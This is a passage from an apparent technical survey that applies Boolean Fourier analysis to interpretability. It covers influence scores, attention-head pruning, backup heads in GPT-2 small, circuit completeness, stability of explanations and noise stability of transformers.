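Activation Spectroscopy returned only the four largest coefficients, which alone give shares of about 0.173 and 0.327, a distance of 0.03 from the truth. Reaching a distance of 0.0 requires assuming that the missing weight is spread evenly over the other twelve sets. The squared coefficients of a Boolean function sum to 1, so the missing weight is 12/64, and an even spread adds 6/64 to every input. This assumption happens to be exactly right for this function, but it may not hold for a real network.

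Using influence as the ground truth also favours a method built to estimate influence. If the ground truth had been the Shapley value, exact Shapley values would have had zero error. Saliency, which ignores signs just as influence does, came closest among the other methods.

In the constant-input test, a fifth input is +1 in every sample, so its true score is zero. Every rival method gave it credit, often more than any other input. But a network trained only on +1 for that input can use it as a fixed offset, in which case removing it changes the output. The rival methods' scores may then be correct for the network, even though the input provides no information about the output in the data. Activation Spectroscopy filters out constants by design, so it was almost certain to do well on this test. The noise test is fairer, and the method clearly outperforms its rivals there with 1,000 samples.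 Its advantage is smaller with 50 samples, when it reliably finds only the largest coefficients.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, the method picked out sensible pixels: the inner bar that separates an 8 from a 0, and the top bar that separates a 7 from a 1. With all ten digits in the data, it picked out the outlines instead. Integrated gradients and saliency returned roughly the same pixels in both settings. In the hidden layers, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the sets returned by the search smaller and left more neurons redundant with those sets.

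The last test uses a version of the language model RoBERTa fine-tuned to recognise emotions in short texts. The search examined a layer-10 block of neurons and returned groups of up to four. The experimenters then changed the neurons in each group on 6,400 sentences, setting active neurons to zero and inactive ones to their mean activation. Changing at least one of the groups altered the classification 32.4 per cent of the time. Without the rate for random groups of the same size, that figure doesn't show that the search found unusually important neurons. In 0.96 per cent of cases, changing a single neuron had a different effect from changing its group. For one sentence about a horror podcast, for example, changing neuron 700 altered the predicted emotion, but changing neurons 436, 700 and 744 together did not. One would expect such cases if neurons encode something jointly, but they are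 rare.

The paper also reports that every on/off pattern in its experiments occurred with only one set of activation values. This is weaker support for reducing neurons to switches than it sounds. In a wide layer, two inputs seldom produce exactly the same pattern, so most patterns occur only once and can have only one set of values.

### Pruning attention heads

In its case study, *ProxySPEX* applies its boosted-tree fit to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Each experiment covers three layers from the start (1–3), middle (14–16) or end (30–32) of the model, which gives 96 heads to switch on or off. The output f is the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions in American history.

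For each group of layers, the experimenters drew 5,000 random masks and set the removed heads' outputs to zero. To make up for the missing heads, they multiplied each layer's combined head output by 32 divided by the number of heads kept in that layer. Each mask took 1.7 seconds, so a group took about two and a half hours on a single GPU. They then searched for the set of heads of a given size that had the highest accuracy predicted by the fitted function, and tested that set on the 111 remaining questions.

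*ProxySPEX* compared its choices with those of a lasso fitted to the same masks and with the best of 5,000 random sets of the required size. Its pruned models had the highest test accuracy in all three groups of layers and at all three sizes. With 111 questions, an accuracy near 70 per cent has a standard error of about four points, so its consistent lead is better evidence than any single gap.

The fit also divides the Fourier weight into the effects of single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions between layers. The share from interactions rises markedly towards the end of the model, and most of the rise is within layers. The experiment's rescaling creates some of the within-layer interaction by making each head's contribution depend on how many other heads in its layer remain. But the early layers are rescaled in the same way, so rescaling doesn't readily explain the rise.

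The study supports modelling interactions when choosing which heads to keep. But like the paper's tests on inputs, it doesn't test a ranking by influence.

### Redundant heads

The simplest case of redundancy is an OR of two heads, where the model gives the right answer (+1) if at least one is present:

f(x) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂.

Removing either head alone from the complete model changes nothing, so a one-at-a-time test scores both at zero, which would suggest that we can delete both. Under random masks, each head is missing half the time, and the other then determines the output. Each head therefore has an influence of ½ and a Banzhaf value of 1. The two influences sum to 1, so the removal bound doesn't justify deleting both.

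This advantage fades as the number of spares grows. In an OR of eleven heads, each head matters only when the other ten are absent, so its influence is 1/1,024. Masks that keep each head with probability 0.1 would remove the other ten 35 per cent of the time. But they would also remove 90 per cent of the rest of the network, and what remains may do nothing useful.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Earlier work on this task, called indirect object identification, had found eleven relevant heads, made up of three "name movers" that help write "Mary" to the output and eight backups. The model's logit for the correct name is 2.57 higher than for the other name, and ablating all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28. Ablating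 all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, whereas the ratio would be 1 for an additive function.

Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed for each head in the intact model can reliably find such backups. A perfectly dormant backup and a useless head can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated. In the OR, for example, removing the second head changes nothing while the first is present. They instead ablate each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once without, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. This growth comes entirely from interactions between the candidate and the removed heads.

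The test measures how often a score ranks a known backup head above another head, where 0.5 is chance. The experimenters' method scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablating single heads and 0.650 for attribution patching. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing each component, for all components at once, by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output. A refined version, AtP*, did best among the scores computed only on the intact model, at 0.665. The difference between AtP* computed with and without the name movers scored 0.938, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the model in those two states rather than from the choice of estimator.

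To use the method, someone must first identify the primary heads. When Gong and colleagues tried other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. Influence doesn't require such a list, and the proof doesn't apply to influence, because one in eight random masks removes all three name movers. But such a mask also removes about 70 other heads, and whether the backups still work without them is an open question.

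### Backups or counterweights?

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the primary heads fail. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such compensating components already work against the main component in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition.

To test this they varied the main component's signal by degrees, on a task where a model judges statements true or false. The dose λ is +1 in the intact model, 0 when the component carries no information about the answer, and −1 when it carries the signal of the opposite answer. For each downstream component they measured how much it added to the correct verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

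contribution = own + γλ.

A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight. Across four models, 68 of the 81 downstream components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. In the name-mover circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

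The law translates simply into Fourier coefficients. If we treat the doses +1 and −1 as a switch for the main component, the downstream component's marginal contribution is own + γx. Its Chow parameter is own/2, and the coefficient of the pair is γ/2. In the OR of two heads, the marginal contribution of the second head is 1 − x₁, so own = 1 and γ = −1. At x₁ = +1, own and γx₁ cancel, and the second head looks dormant.

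On/off masks can't settle whether a component acts as a backup that switches on at some threshold or compensates in proportion to the intervention, because they test only two strengths and both responses can give the same coefficients. Tests at intermediate strengths favour a proportional response for the components that Ahmad and colleagues tested. Intervention strength also varies in ablation, since replacing an activation with zero or an average changes it by a different amount on each prompt. A coefficient averaged over prompts can therefore mix weak and strong interventions.

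### Ablating many heads at random

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, come closest to scoring heads by their average effect over random masks. To find which heads carry information from the image to the text, they asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. They removed a head by replacing only what it reads from the image with an average.

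When they removed one head at a time from LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80 per cent of cases no head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the logit difference. They then removed many heads together, repeated this with different sets, and fitted a linear model to the logits. If each head is kept with probability ½, the slopes of such a fit estimate the Banzhaf values. The average R² was above 0.77 for every model, so additive scores explain most of the variation even though single removals show almost nothing.

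To check the ranking, Kim and colleagues started with all heads removed and restored them in order of their slopes until the logit reached 80 per cent of its normal value. They also removed heads from the complete model, in the same order, until the logit fell below 20 per cent. In both tests, ranking by slope required fewer heads than a random order, single-head ablation or the common practice of ranking heads by their attention to the image. Heads that attended more to the image didn't necessarily have larger slopes.

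Destroying the behaviour took many more heads than restoring it, and the difference grew with model size. An OR of two heads behaves this way, since one head is enough to restore the output but both must be removed to destroy it. Larger models therefore seem to contain more spare heads.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small without using random masks. Using only the model's weights, Wang grouped heads by how closely the directions one head writes to match the directions another reads from. One group of 30 heads included all five of the known induction heads, which copy text that appeared earlier in the prompt. Ablating those five destroyed 60.8 per cent of the model's ability to copy, and ablating all 30 destroyed 94.7 per cent. Ablating random groups of the same size, matched by layer, had a median effect of 1.9 per cent. Ablating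 any one of the other 25 heads alone had almost no effect, which is consistent with redundancy.

### AND gates and OR gates

If a circuit contains OR gates, the parts a search can find depend on which run of the model it starts from. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two procedures. "Noising" starts from a normal run and replaces one part at a time with its value on an altered input. "Denoising" starts from the run on the altered input and restores one part at a time.

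In terms of masks, noising measures a component's marginal contribution when all the others are present, and denoising measures it when all the others are absent. The table gives both values for an OR, an AND, a simple sum, and the control input x₁ of the selector, which determines whether the selector outputs x₂ or x₃.

| Part | Effect in noising | Effect in denoising | Banzhaf value | Influence | Pair coefficients |
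|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either input of OR | 0 | 2 | 1 | ½ | −½ |
| Either input of AND | 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Either input of (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | 0 |
| Control of the selector | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ and −½ |

Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they miss all or part of an OR. Chen and colleagues note that a greedy search, which makes each removal permanent before trying the next, keeps only one branch of an OR, and which one depends on the search order. Gradient methods such as attribution patching keep neither branch. Chen and colleagues propose running both noising and denoising. Connections that only noising finds belong to ANDs, those that only denoising finds belong to ORs, and those that both find are additive.

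They tried this on GPT-2 small with three tasks. The combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as noising circuits of the same size, and removing them did more damage, as expected if they include the spares. In the name-mover task, ORs almost always joined heads with the same function, while ANDs usually joined heads with different functions. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections at a time. Removing one connection from an OR had little effect, but this is partly circular, because that is how a connection comes to count as an OR.

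*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which examines how well located circuits hold up in post-training, adopts the same gates and the same combined procedure.

The scheme misses the selector's control input, which has no effect in either procedure, so a head that routes information in this way would go unnoticed. Influence detects the control input, but gives it the same score of ½ as the inputs of an OR or an AND. An experimenter can use influence to choose which heads to examine, then use the pair coefficients to determine whether two of them are substitutes (negative) or partners (positive).

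### Circuits with provable guarantees

These methods all test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's for every input in a continuous region. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and give it to a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs.

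They tested the method on small image classifiers, removing neurons or filters one at a time as long as the verifier could still certify the circuit. On CIFAR-10, a set of images of everyday objects, an ordinary search based on sampled inputs took 0.23 seconds and found circuits with 16 filters on average, but only 46.5 per cent remained valid throughout the region. The certified circuits had 19 filters and took about 50 minutes each to find. On the other three datasets, between 9.5 and 27.6 per cent of the ordinary circuits remained valid. A second guarantee covers the values that replace the removed parts. Circuits found using zeros or averages as replacements often failed when the replacements could take any value the network could produce in the region.

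Such a guarantee is stronger than any bound based on influence, which limits only the average error over random masks. It isn't yet available for language models because verifiers can't handle networks that large.

Hadad and colleagues look for circuits from which no part can be removed without breaking the circuit. In an OR of two heads, where either head is enough, such a circuit contains only one head and therefore omits the backup. Their method for finding the smallest possible circuit also collects "blocking sets", groups of parts whose joint removal leaves no working circuit. In the OR, the only blocking set is the pair of heads, so a list of these sets would reveal the redundancy that the circuit omits.

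### Influence against attribution patching

None of these studies ranks the parts of a large circuit by influence and compares the result with attribution patching on a shared benchmark. *ProxySPEX* compares its choice of heads with a lasso's, Kim and colleagues compare theirs with single ablations and attention weights, and Gong and colleagues test attribution patching against a score that isn't influence.

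Agreement with attribution patching would be a poor test because its variants disagree with each other. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two of these variants to score the components of five language models on six tasks. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.36. For the same task, the two methods produced circuits that shared 23 per cent of their combined components. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, sharing 56 per cent, when both came from EAP-IG, the variant that averages the gradient along a path between two inputs.

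Li and Subramani also found that the right unit to score is unclear. Circuits made of heads and whole neuron blocks were consistent, with a median of 88.6 per cent of each example's EAP-IG circuit recurring in at least half of the examples. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own, a difference of 0.7 percentage points. Circuits of single neurons were specific to their task, but the recurring share was only 3.9 per cent. A head with high influence could likewise matter for this task alone or for every task, and only a comparison across tasks would show which.

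The eight known backups in GPT-2 small would make a better benchmark, because attribution patching has already been scored on them. If the output is ±1, such as whether the model prefers the right name, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 300,000 runs are enough to estimate the influence of all 144 heads to within 0.05, which is feasible for a model this small. That precision might still be too low, because if the three name movers and eight backups behaved like a pure OR, each would have an influence of about 0.001 under masks that keep each head with probability 1/2. The benchmark would then need masks that remove the name movers more often while keeping most of the other heads.

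## What does noise sensitivity show about a model and its explanations?

A ranking of features often ends up as a short list, such as the highest-scoring quarter of an image's patches. If the list explains the prediction well, showing the model a few more patches shouldn't change its answer. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the patches that LIME picked from a photograph of a loggerhead turtle were enough for the model to recognise the turtle, but with three more patches it predicted "coral reef".

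### The stability rate and its certificate

Jin and colleagues measure this with the stability rate, τ_r. It is the probability that the model's prediction stays the same when a set of at most r further features, drawn uniformly from all such sets, is added to the explanation. If τ_r = 1, the explanation is "hard stable" at radius r.

This test is a one-sided version of noise sensitivity that starts from a chosen mask instead of a random one and only switches patches on. With 196 patches and 49 selected, there are 148 masks at r = 1, which are the explanation itself and 147 masks with one more patch. So τ₁ is 1 − k/148, where k is the number of absent patches that are pivotal. For moderate r, most draws add exactly r patches, because there are far more sets of that size than of smaller sizes. But at r = 100, a typical draw adds only about 74, and the test is nearly the same as switching on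 each remaining patch by coin flip.

To estimate τ_r, draw N masks and record how often the prediction survives. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Jin and colleagues set both ε and δ to 0.1, which gives 2.996/0.02, or 150 masks. Reducing the error to 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence requires 1,060 masks. The number of masks doesn't depend on the number of features or on r, because the experimenter is estimating a single number.

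If the prediction stays the same under all 22 sampled masks, we can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that at most 10 per cent of all masks change it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, but it is much weaker than the name suggests. If exactly one of the 147 absent patches changes the prediction at r = 1, even a sample of 150 masks misses it 36 per cent of the time.

### Why masking is different from flipping

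An earlier method by Xue, Alur and Wong, multiplicative smoothing (MuS), gives a guarantee without exceptions. It replaces the model with its average output over random maskings that keep each present feature with probability λ. Adding one feature can change any class probability by at most λ, so a prediction that leads the runner-up by a margin g stays the same for up to g/(2λ) additions. Since g is at most 1, MuS can certify at most two added features when λ = 0.25. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, not the original. Jin and colleagues' sampling certificates were typically much stronger, although MuS could be competitive on text at small radii with very heavy smoothing.

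MuS smoothing looks like the noise in noise stability, but it acts differently on the Fourier expansion. Flipping treats both states of a switch alike, so averaging over the flips multiplies each product x^S by ρ^|S|. Masking turns switches off but never on. The average of xᵢ after masking is λxᵢ − (1 − λ), and for two features with λ = ½ the product becomes

(½x₁ − ½)(½x₂ − ½) = ¼x₁x₂ − ¼x₁ − ¼x₂ + ¼.

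Flip noise with ρ = ½ would leave only ¼x₁x₂. Masking also moves weight from the pair to its subsets, which are the two single features and the empty set. XOR's Chow parameters are all zero, but once it is smoothed by masking, each input has a Chow parameter of ¼. Scores computed on a model smoothed this way can therefore credit features with separate effects that they don't have in the original.

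Jin and colleagues avoid this mixing by writing f as a sum of AND functions. Let [T] be 1 if every feature in T is present and 0 otherwise. The selector, for example, is

f = −1 + 2[3] + 2[1,2] − 2[1,3].

A random masking keeps all of T with probability λ^|T|, so smoothing only multiplies the coefficient of [T] by that factor. The selector becomes −1 + 2λ[3] + 2λ²[1,2] − 2λ²[1,3]. The disadvantage of AND functions is that they are correlated, so their squared coefficients don't add up to the variance and the formula for influence no longer applies.

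### What the smoothing theorem leaves open

For an output between 0 and 1, the theorem counts a prediction as unchanged if the output moves by at most γ. Let Q be the sum of the absolute values of the AND coefficients that adding features can activate, each weighted by the probability that a random draw activates it. The average change in output is at most Q, so τ_r is at least 1 − Q/γ. Smoothing shrinks each of these coefficients to at most λ times its size, which raises the lower bound to 1 − λQ/γ. With Q/γ = 0.4 and λ = ½, the bound rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

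The published formula for Q includes only sets made up entirely of added features and wrongly omits sets that mix added features with features in the explanation. For the AND of two features with {1} as the explanation, adding feature 2 moves the output from 0 to 1, but the formula gives Q = 0. Including the mixed sets repairs the proof, because smoothing shrinks their coefficients too.

Even after this repair, the theorem shows only that smoothing raises a lower bound on the stability rate, and the true rate can fall. Suppose a model with two features has a decision boundary of 0.5 and gives a class a score of 0 when only feature 2 is present and 0.6 on every other mask. The explanation {1} is perfectly stable. After smoothing with λ = ½, the score is still 0.6 for {1} but only 0.45 for {1, 2}, so τ₁ drops from 1 to ½. The theorem also treats γ as fixed, although smoothing changes how far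 the output is from the boundary.

### Which explanations were stable

Jin and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer and two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ResNet18, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They also tested RoBERTa, a text model, on 10,653 tweets from six classification tasks. They ranked the patches or tokens using LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and a newer gradient method called MFABA, as well as at random, and selected the top quarter from each ranking.

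On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by the two gradient methods. All four beat the random ranking. On tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart. Jin and colleagues note that the results depend on using a top quarter and on how the experimenter masks a feature.

Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally made the models more stable, most clearly for the two ResNets and at small radii. It reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas the heavier smoothing required for useful MuS certificates reduced it substantially. The two transformers lost accuracy more gradually, probably because they had already been trained with random masking. These tests used randomly selected features, so they don't show that smoothing improves the explanations people would use.

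### Stable but wrong

A stable explanation can be wrong. Suppose a model's prediction depends on one patch out of 196, and an explanation selects 49 others. Adding up to ten random patches includes the decisive one only about 7 per cent of the time, so the explanation has a stability rate of 0.93. The definition also compares each new prediction with the prediction from the selected patches alone, not with the prediction for the complete image. If the model classifies a turtle as a reef from the selected patches, and adding more doesn't correct it, the explanation counts as stable. Every explanation of a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable.

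"Stability" also has other meanings in this literature. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) measures how much attribution scores change when a little noise is added to the input. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes variants that compare this change with the change in the input, the model's internal representation or its logits. These measures test the attribution method, while the stability rate fixes the explanation and tests the model's response to it. They have a similar weakness, because a method that returned the same scores for every input would look perfectly stable.

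### Noise stability of transformers

Noise can also characterise the model itself, without any explanation. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) replaces the ±1 switches with normally distributed numbers, which are closer to the embeddings that a transformer processes. It forms a noisy copy of an input X, Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)Z, where Z is fresh noise, and defines noise stability as the average of f(X)f(Y). The formula Σ ρᵏ · Wᵏ still holds if Wᵏ is the weight on Hermite polynomials of degree k, which replace the products of switches.

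As with switches, high stability limits the weight at high degree. If noise removes a share δ of the total weight, at most δ/(1 − ρ^T) of the total is at degree T or higher. For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.02, at most about 2.5 per cent is at degree 15 or higher. As in the test of linear fit, a large average output can make a model look simpler than it is.

Haris and colleagues prefer noise stability to average sensitivity (total influence) for two reasons. Average sensitivity has no natural extension to real-valued inputs, and the limit it gives on the number of influential tokens, through Friedgut's theorem, is far above the number they measured. They ran GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma on 256 tokens of text and scored each token by the average size of the output's gradient with respect to it. Only five to ten tokens had at least a tenth of the total, and the first and last tokens consistently scored highest.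 By their calculation, Friedgut's theorem would allow up to 1,024 influential tokens.

That comparison is weak evidence against average sensitivity. In any model, at most ten tokens can each have at least a tenth of the total, and 1,024 is more than the number of tokens in the text. The total is still concentrated, since five such tokens hold at least half of it. Noise stability doesn't explain this concentration either, because a majority vote is stable under noise even though it depends equally on every input.

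The better argument for noise stability is that it gives tighter bounds on high-degree weight. For weight at degree 15 or more, the bound from noise stability was half the bound from average sensitivity for BERT, about a sixth for GPT-2 and about a tenth for RoBERTa. The bounds rule out very large interactions but still allow many smaller ones, because 256 tokens contain about 4 × 10²² sets of 14.

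For single layers, Haris and colleagues derive the stability exactly or in the limit of large embeddings. For a ReLU with a standard normal input it is

(1/2π) · (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)).

This equals ½ at ρ = 1 and about 0.159 at ρ = 0, so the variance is 0.341. The weight at degree 1 is the coefficient of ρ in its expansion, ¼. A linear fit therefore explains about 73 per cent of the neuron's variance.

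An attention layer with random weights behaves like the selector. In the limit, each position copies information from one other position, and noise can change which one. The layer's stability is proportional to ρ · s(ρ), where s(ρ) is the probability that noise leaves the chosen position unchanged. The selector's stability, ½ρ + ½ρ², has the same form, with s(ρ) = (1 + ρ)/2.

No comparable theorem covers a deep transformer. Haris and colleagues chained the single-layer formulas together and predicted that stability would settle at a positive level, but in most of their simulations it faded to zero. They also found that a transformer learning the parity of a few hidden bits starts training very stable, and its stability then falls towards the low value of the target function. The fall begins well before the error on new data drops.

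### The preference for low sensitivity

The high stability of a newly initialized transformer is one sign of a broader bias toward functions with low total influence. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gave an early theoretical explanation. It proved that a transformer can be highly sensitive to its input only in very sharp minima, where a slight change to its weights greatly increases its error. The theorem concerns very long inputs and encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. It describes where good solutions lie but doesn't prove that training fails to reach them.

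Part of the difficulty is a limit on what shallow transformers can compute. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that a one-layer transformer with n input bits has total influence at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors. Parity has total influence n, so one layer can't compute it. A four-layer transformer built from fairly realistic components can, so for deeper models the obstacle is learning to compute it.

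Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study the weights from which training starts. When inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some inputs at which few or no single-bit flips change its output. Parity has no such inputs, and the weights that compute it have zero volume in the space of all weights. The same holds for a function that copies its first bit, even though its total influence is only 1, so low total influence alone doesn't make a function easy for a transformer. In their experiments, the preference for low sensitivity persisted after training.

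In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) show that this preference can lead to the wrong function. They flipped each input bit in the training data with probability p, kept the correct labels, and tested the models on clean inputs. On majority votes of three or five hidden bits, the median transformer out of 300 beat the best of 300 LSTMs, an older kind of network. Transformers also learned the parity of four out of 20 bits more often than LSTMs did.

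However, parity functions and majorities of an odd number of bits are special cases, because the best prediction from noisy inputs is the function itself. This isn't true of a two-bit AND. If noise flips each bit with probability p and both noisy inputs are on, both true inputs are on with probability (1 − p)². When p exceeds 0.29, this is below one half, so the best guess is "false" for every input. On 3,200 random functions of a few bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but generally failed on clean data.

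To separate this effect from the preference for simplicity, Peters and colleagues built a function for which a much less sensitive function predicts the noisy data almost equally well. Transformers drifted towards the less sensitive function. They could learn the true function with an extra term in the training objective that penalised low sensitivity, but only if the experimenters tuned the penalty carefully. The experiment used a single artificial function and flipped a fifth of the bits, which is far more noise than many natural datasets contain.

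### Consequences for attribution

A preference for low total influence helps attribution because it limits the weight on large interactions. If the remaining weight is also sparse, a short list of coefficients describes the function well. The fits to short film reviews have low total influence, which is consistent with this. Parity is the opposite case, because it does not show up in scores for single features or small groups.

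The preference can also make a feature's influence on the model differ from its influence on the true label. A transformer trained on noisy examples of AND may learn to answer "false" every time. Both features then correctly receive influence scores of zero for that model, even though together they determine the true label.

Low sensitivity also doesn't guarantee that single-feature scores are enough. The four-bit parity that transformers learned has a total influence of 4 out of a possible 20, yet all its Chow parameters and Shapley values are zero. An experimenter can find the interaction among 20 features by checking all 4,845 sets of four, but 1,000 features have 41 billion such sets. Boosted trees also do poorly on interactions of this kind.

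## Where does the assumption of binary inputs break down?

Nearly every formula so far treats features as independent switches, each on half the time, with one fixed meaning for "off". In practice, an experimenter may want to remove only a few words, neurons tend to fire together, there are several ways to remove an attention head, and activations vary in size. Each problem can be fixed, but the fixes have drawbacks.

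### Switches that are not on half the time

In an AND of ten features, each feature is pivotal only when the other nine are present. If each feature is present independently with probability p, this happens with probability p⁹, which is 0.002 at p = 0.5 and 0.63 at p = 0.95. Uniform masks (p = 0.5) would make all ten features look negligible, although removing any one of them from the complete input changes the output.

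Fourier analysis still works at other values of p, but it needs different building blocks. A switch that is on 95 per cent of the time has a mean of 0.9, so products such as x₁x₂ no longer average to zero. Saunshi and colleagues use the standard remedy, which replaces each xᵢ with

φ(xᵢ) = (xᵢ − μ)/σ, where μ = 2p − 1 and σ² = 4p(1 − p).

The variable φ(xᵢ) has mean 0 and variance 1. Every function again has exactly one expansion Σ f̂(S) · φ^S, where φ^S is the product of φ(xᵢ) over all i in S, and the squared coefficients again add up to E[f²]. At p = ½ this is the ordinary expansion.

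Influence now splits into two quantities. The first is still the probability that flipping feature i changes the output, but with the mask drawn at the new rate. Seshadhri, Smith and colleagues (2014) needed this version in *Characterizing short-term stability for Boolean networks over any distribution of transfer functions* to study models of gene regulation, in which each node's next state is a function of a few other nodes. After one node is flipped, each early step multiplies the expected number of altered nodes by the total influence at the network's current share of +1 states. In one biologically motivated family, the average state settles near 0.9, where total influence is about 0.3, so the disturbance dies out.

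The second quantity, which we can call variance-based influence, is the sum of f̂(S)² over the sets S that contain i. The part of f that involves feature i is σφ(xᵢ) · Dᵢf, so this sum is σ² times the mean of (Dᵢf)². For a Boolean function, it is σ² times the flip probability. For the AND at p = 0.95, the flip probability is 0.63 and σ² is 0.19, so the variance-based influence is 0.12. It measures how much of the output's variation involves the feature, while the flip probability measures how often changing the feature would change the output. The variance-based influence is small here because a feature that is nearly always present causes little variation.

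The choice of p can change more than the size of a score:

| Quantity | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip probability, each feature in an AND of ten | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.002 | 0.63 |
| Flip probability, each feature in an OR of ten | 0.63 | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Average effect of adding a feature, XOR of two | +1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| R² of the best additive explanation, XOR of two | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

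When each feature is kept with probability p = 0.95, XOR looks almost additive because a mask seldom removes both features. Each feature appears to lower the output, whereas at p = 0.05 each appears to raise it. The choice of p therefore determines what the attributions measure. A high p shows which features the model needs when its input is nearly complete, and a low p shows which features can produce the output almost alone.

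Kim and colleagues removed 75 per cent of the heads in each run, so their slopes estimate a head's average effect when about a quarter of the heads remain, not its Banzhaf value. They also tried removal rates from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent. At rates above 50 per cent, their rankings needed fewer heads both to restore the behaviour and to destroy it, which they attribute to reduced interaction between heads. The result also fits the table, because spare heads form ORs, which show up when few heads remain.

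Estimation requires more masks as p moves away from ½. At p = 0.95, a given feature is absent from only one mask in 20, and estimating its average effect takes about five times as many masks as at p = 0.5. The Shapley value avoids the choice of p by averaging over all rates, but for XOR that average is zero, which hides the change of sign.

For monotone functions, an experimenter can find the rates that matter with little computation by sweeping p, recording only the average output, and looking for the steepest part of the curve. This works because of the Margulis-Russo formula, which equates the sum of the flip probabilities with the slope of the chance of a +1 output as a function of p.

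### Features that move together

Using recorded activity patterns avoids the unnatural states that random masks can produce, but the features are then correlated. Suppose two neurons, x₁ and x₂, are each active half the time and agree on 95 per cent of inputs, and the output is x₁. The correlation between the output and x₂ is 0.9, although the function ignores x₂. Because x₁ and x₂ are no longer orthogonal, a coefficient computed for one also reflects the effect of the other.

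*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* sets the output to zero for every unseen pattern, a step called a projection. The resulting function g has an ordinary Fourier expansion, with coefficients

ĝ(S) = 2⁻ⁿ Σ f(x) · x^S, summed over the patterns in the data.

Unseen patterns contribute nothing to this sum, so the method never has to run the network in an unnatural state. Sampling uniformly from the seen patterns estimates every coefficient up to a common factor, so the Goldreich–Levin search works as before.

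However, setting the output to 0 for unseen patterns affects the scores. In the paper's five-neuron example, where only four of the 32 patterns occur, eight sets of neurons have a coefficient of ⅛ and the rest have zero. Each neuron belongs to four of those eight sets, so all five have an influence of 4/64 = 1/16, including neuron 5, which is on in every pattern that occurs. They all have influence because flipping any neuron in a seen pattern produces an unseen one, which changes the output from ±1 to 0.

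When no two seen patterns differ in exactly one neuron, as one would expect in a wide layer, every neuron likewise has an influence of ½E[g²], whatever the network computes. The method therefore needs its filter against redundant neurons for the results to be informative about importance.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, change the building blocks instead of the function. Let p_S(x) be the probability that the features in S take the values they have in x. The new building block for S is

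ψ_S(x) = x^S / (2^|S| · p_S(x)).

If all patterns are equally likely, p_S(x) is 2^−|S| and ψ_S is the ordinary product. For independent switches with unequal probabilities, ψ_S is φ^S up to a constant factor. For the two correlated neurons, ψ₁ = x₁ and ψ₂ = x₂. The pair's block is about 0.53 when the neurons agree and −10 when they disagree.

Each block is uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its features. If we multiply ψ_S by such a function and average over the data, the probability p_S in the average cancels the p_S in the denominator, leaving a sum of signs in which every +1 has a matching −1. Ferrere and colleagues prove that every function has exactly one expansion in these blocks if every pattern has a non-zero probability. A feature that the function ignores gets no terms. For the output x₁, the expansion is just ψ₁, so x₂ correctly scores zero.

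One drawback is that blocks for overlapping or separate sets can still be correlated, as ψ₁ and ψ₂ are here. The function x₁ + x₂ has a variance of 3.8, but the squares of its two terms average 1 each. The remaining 1.8 comes from the correlation and belongs to neither neuron alone. The squared coefficients therefore don't add up to the variance, and the formula for influence fails.

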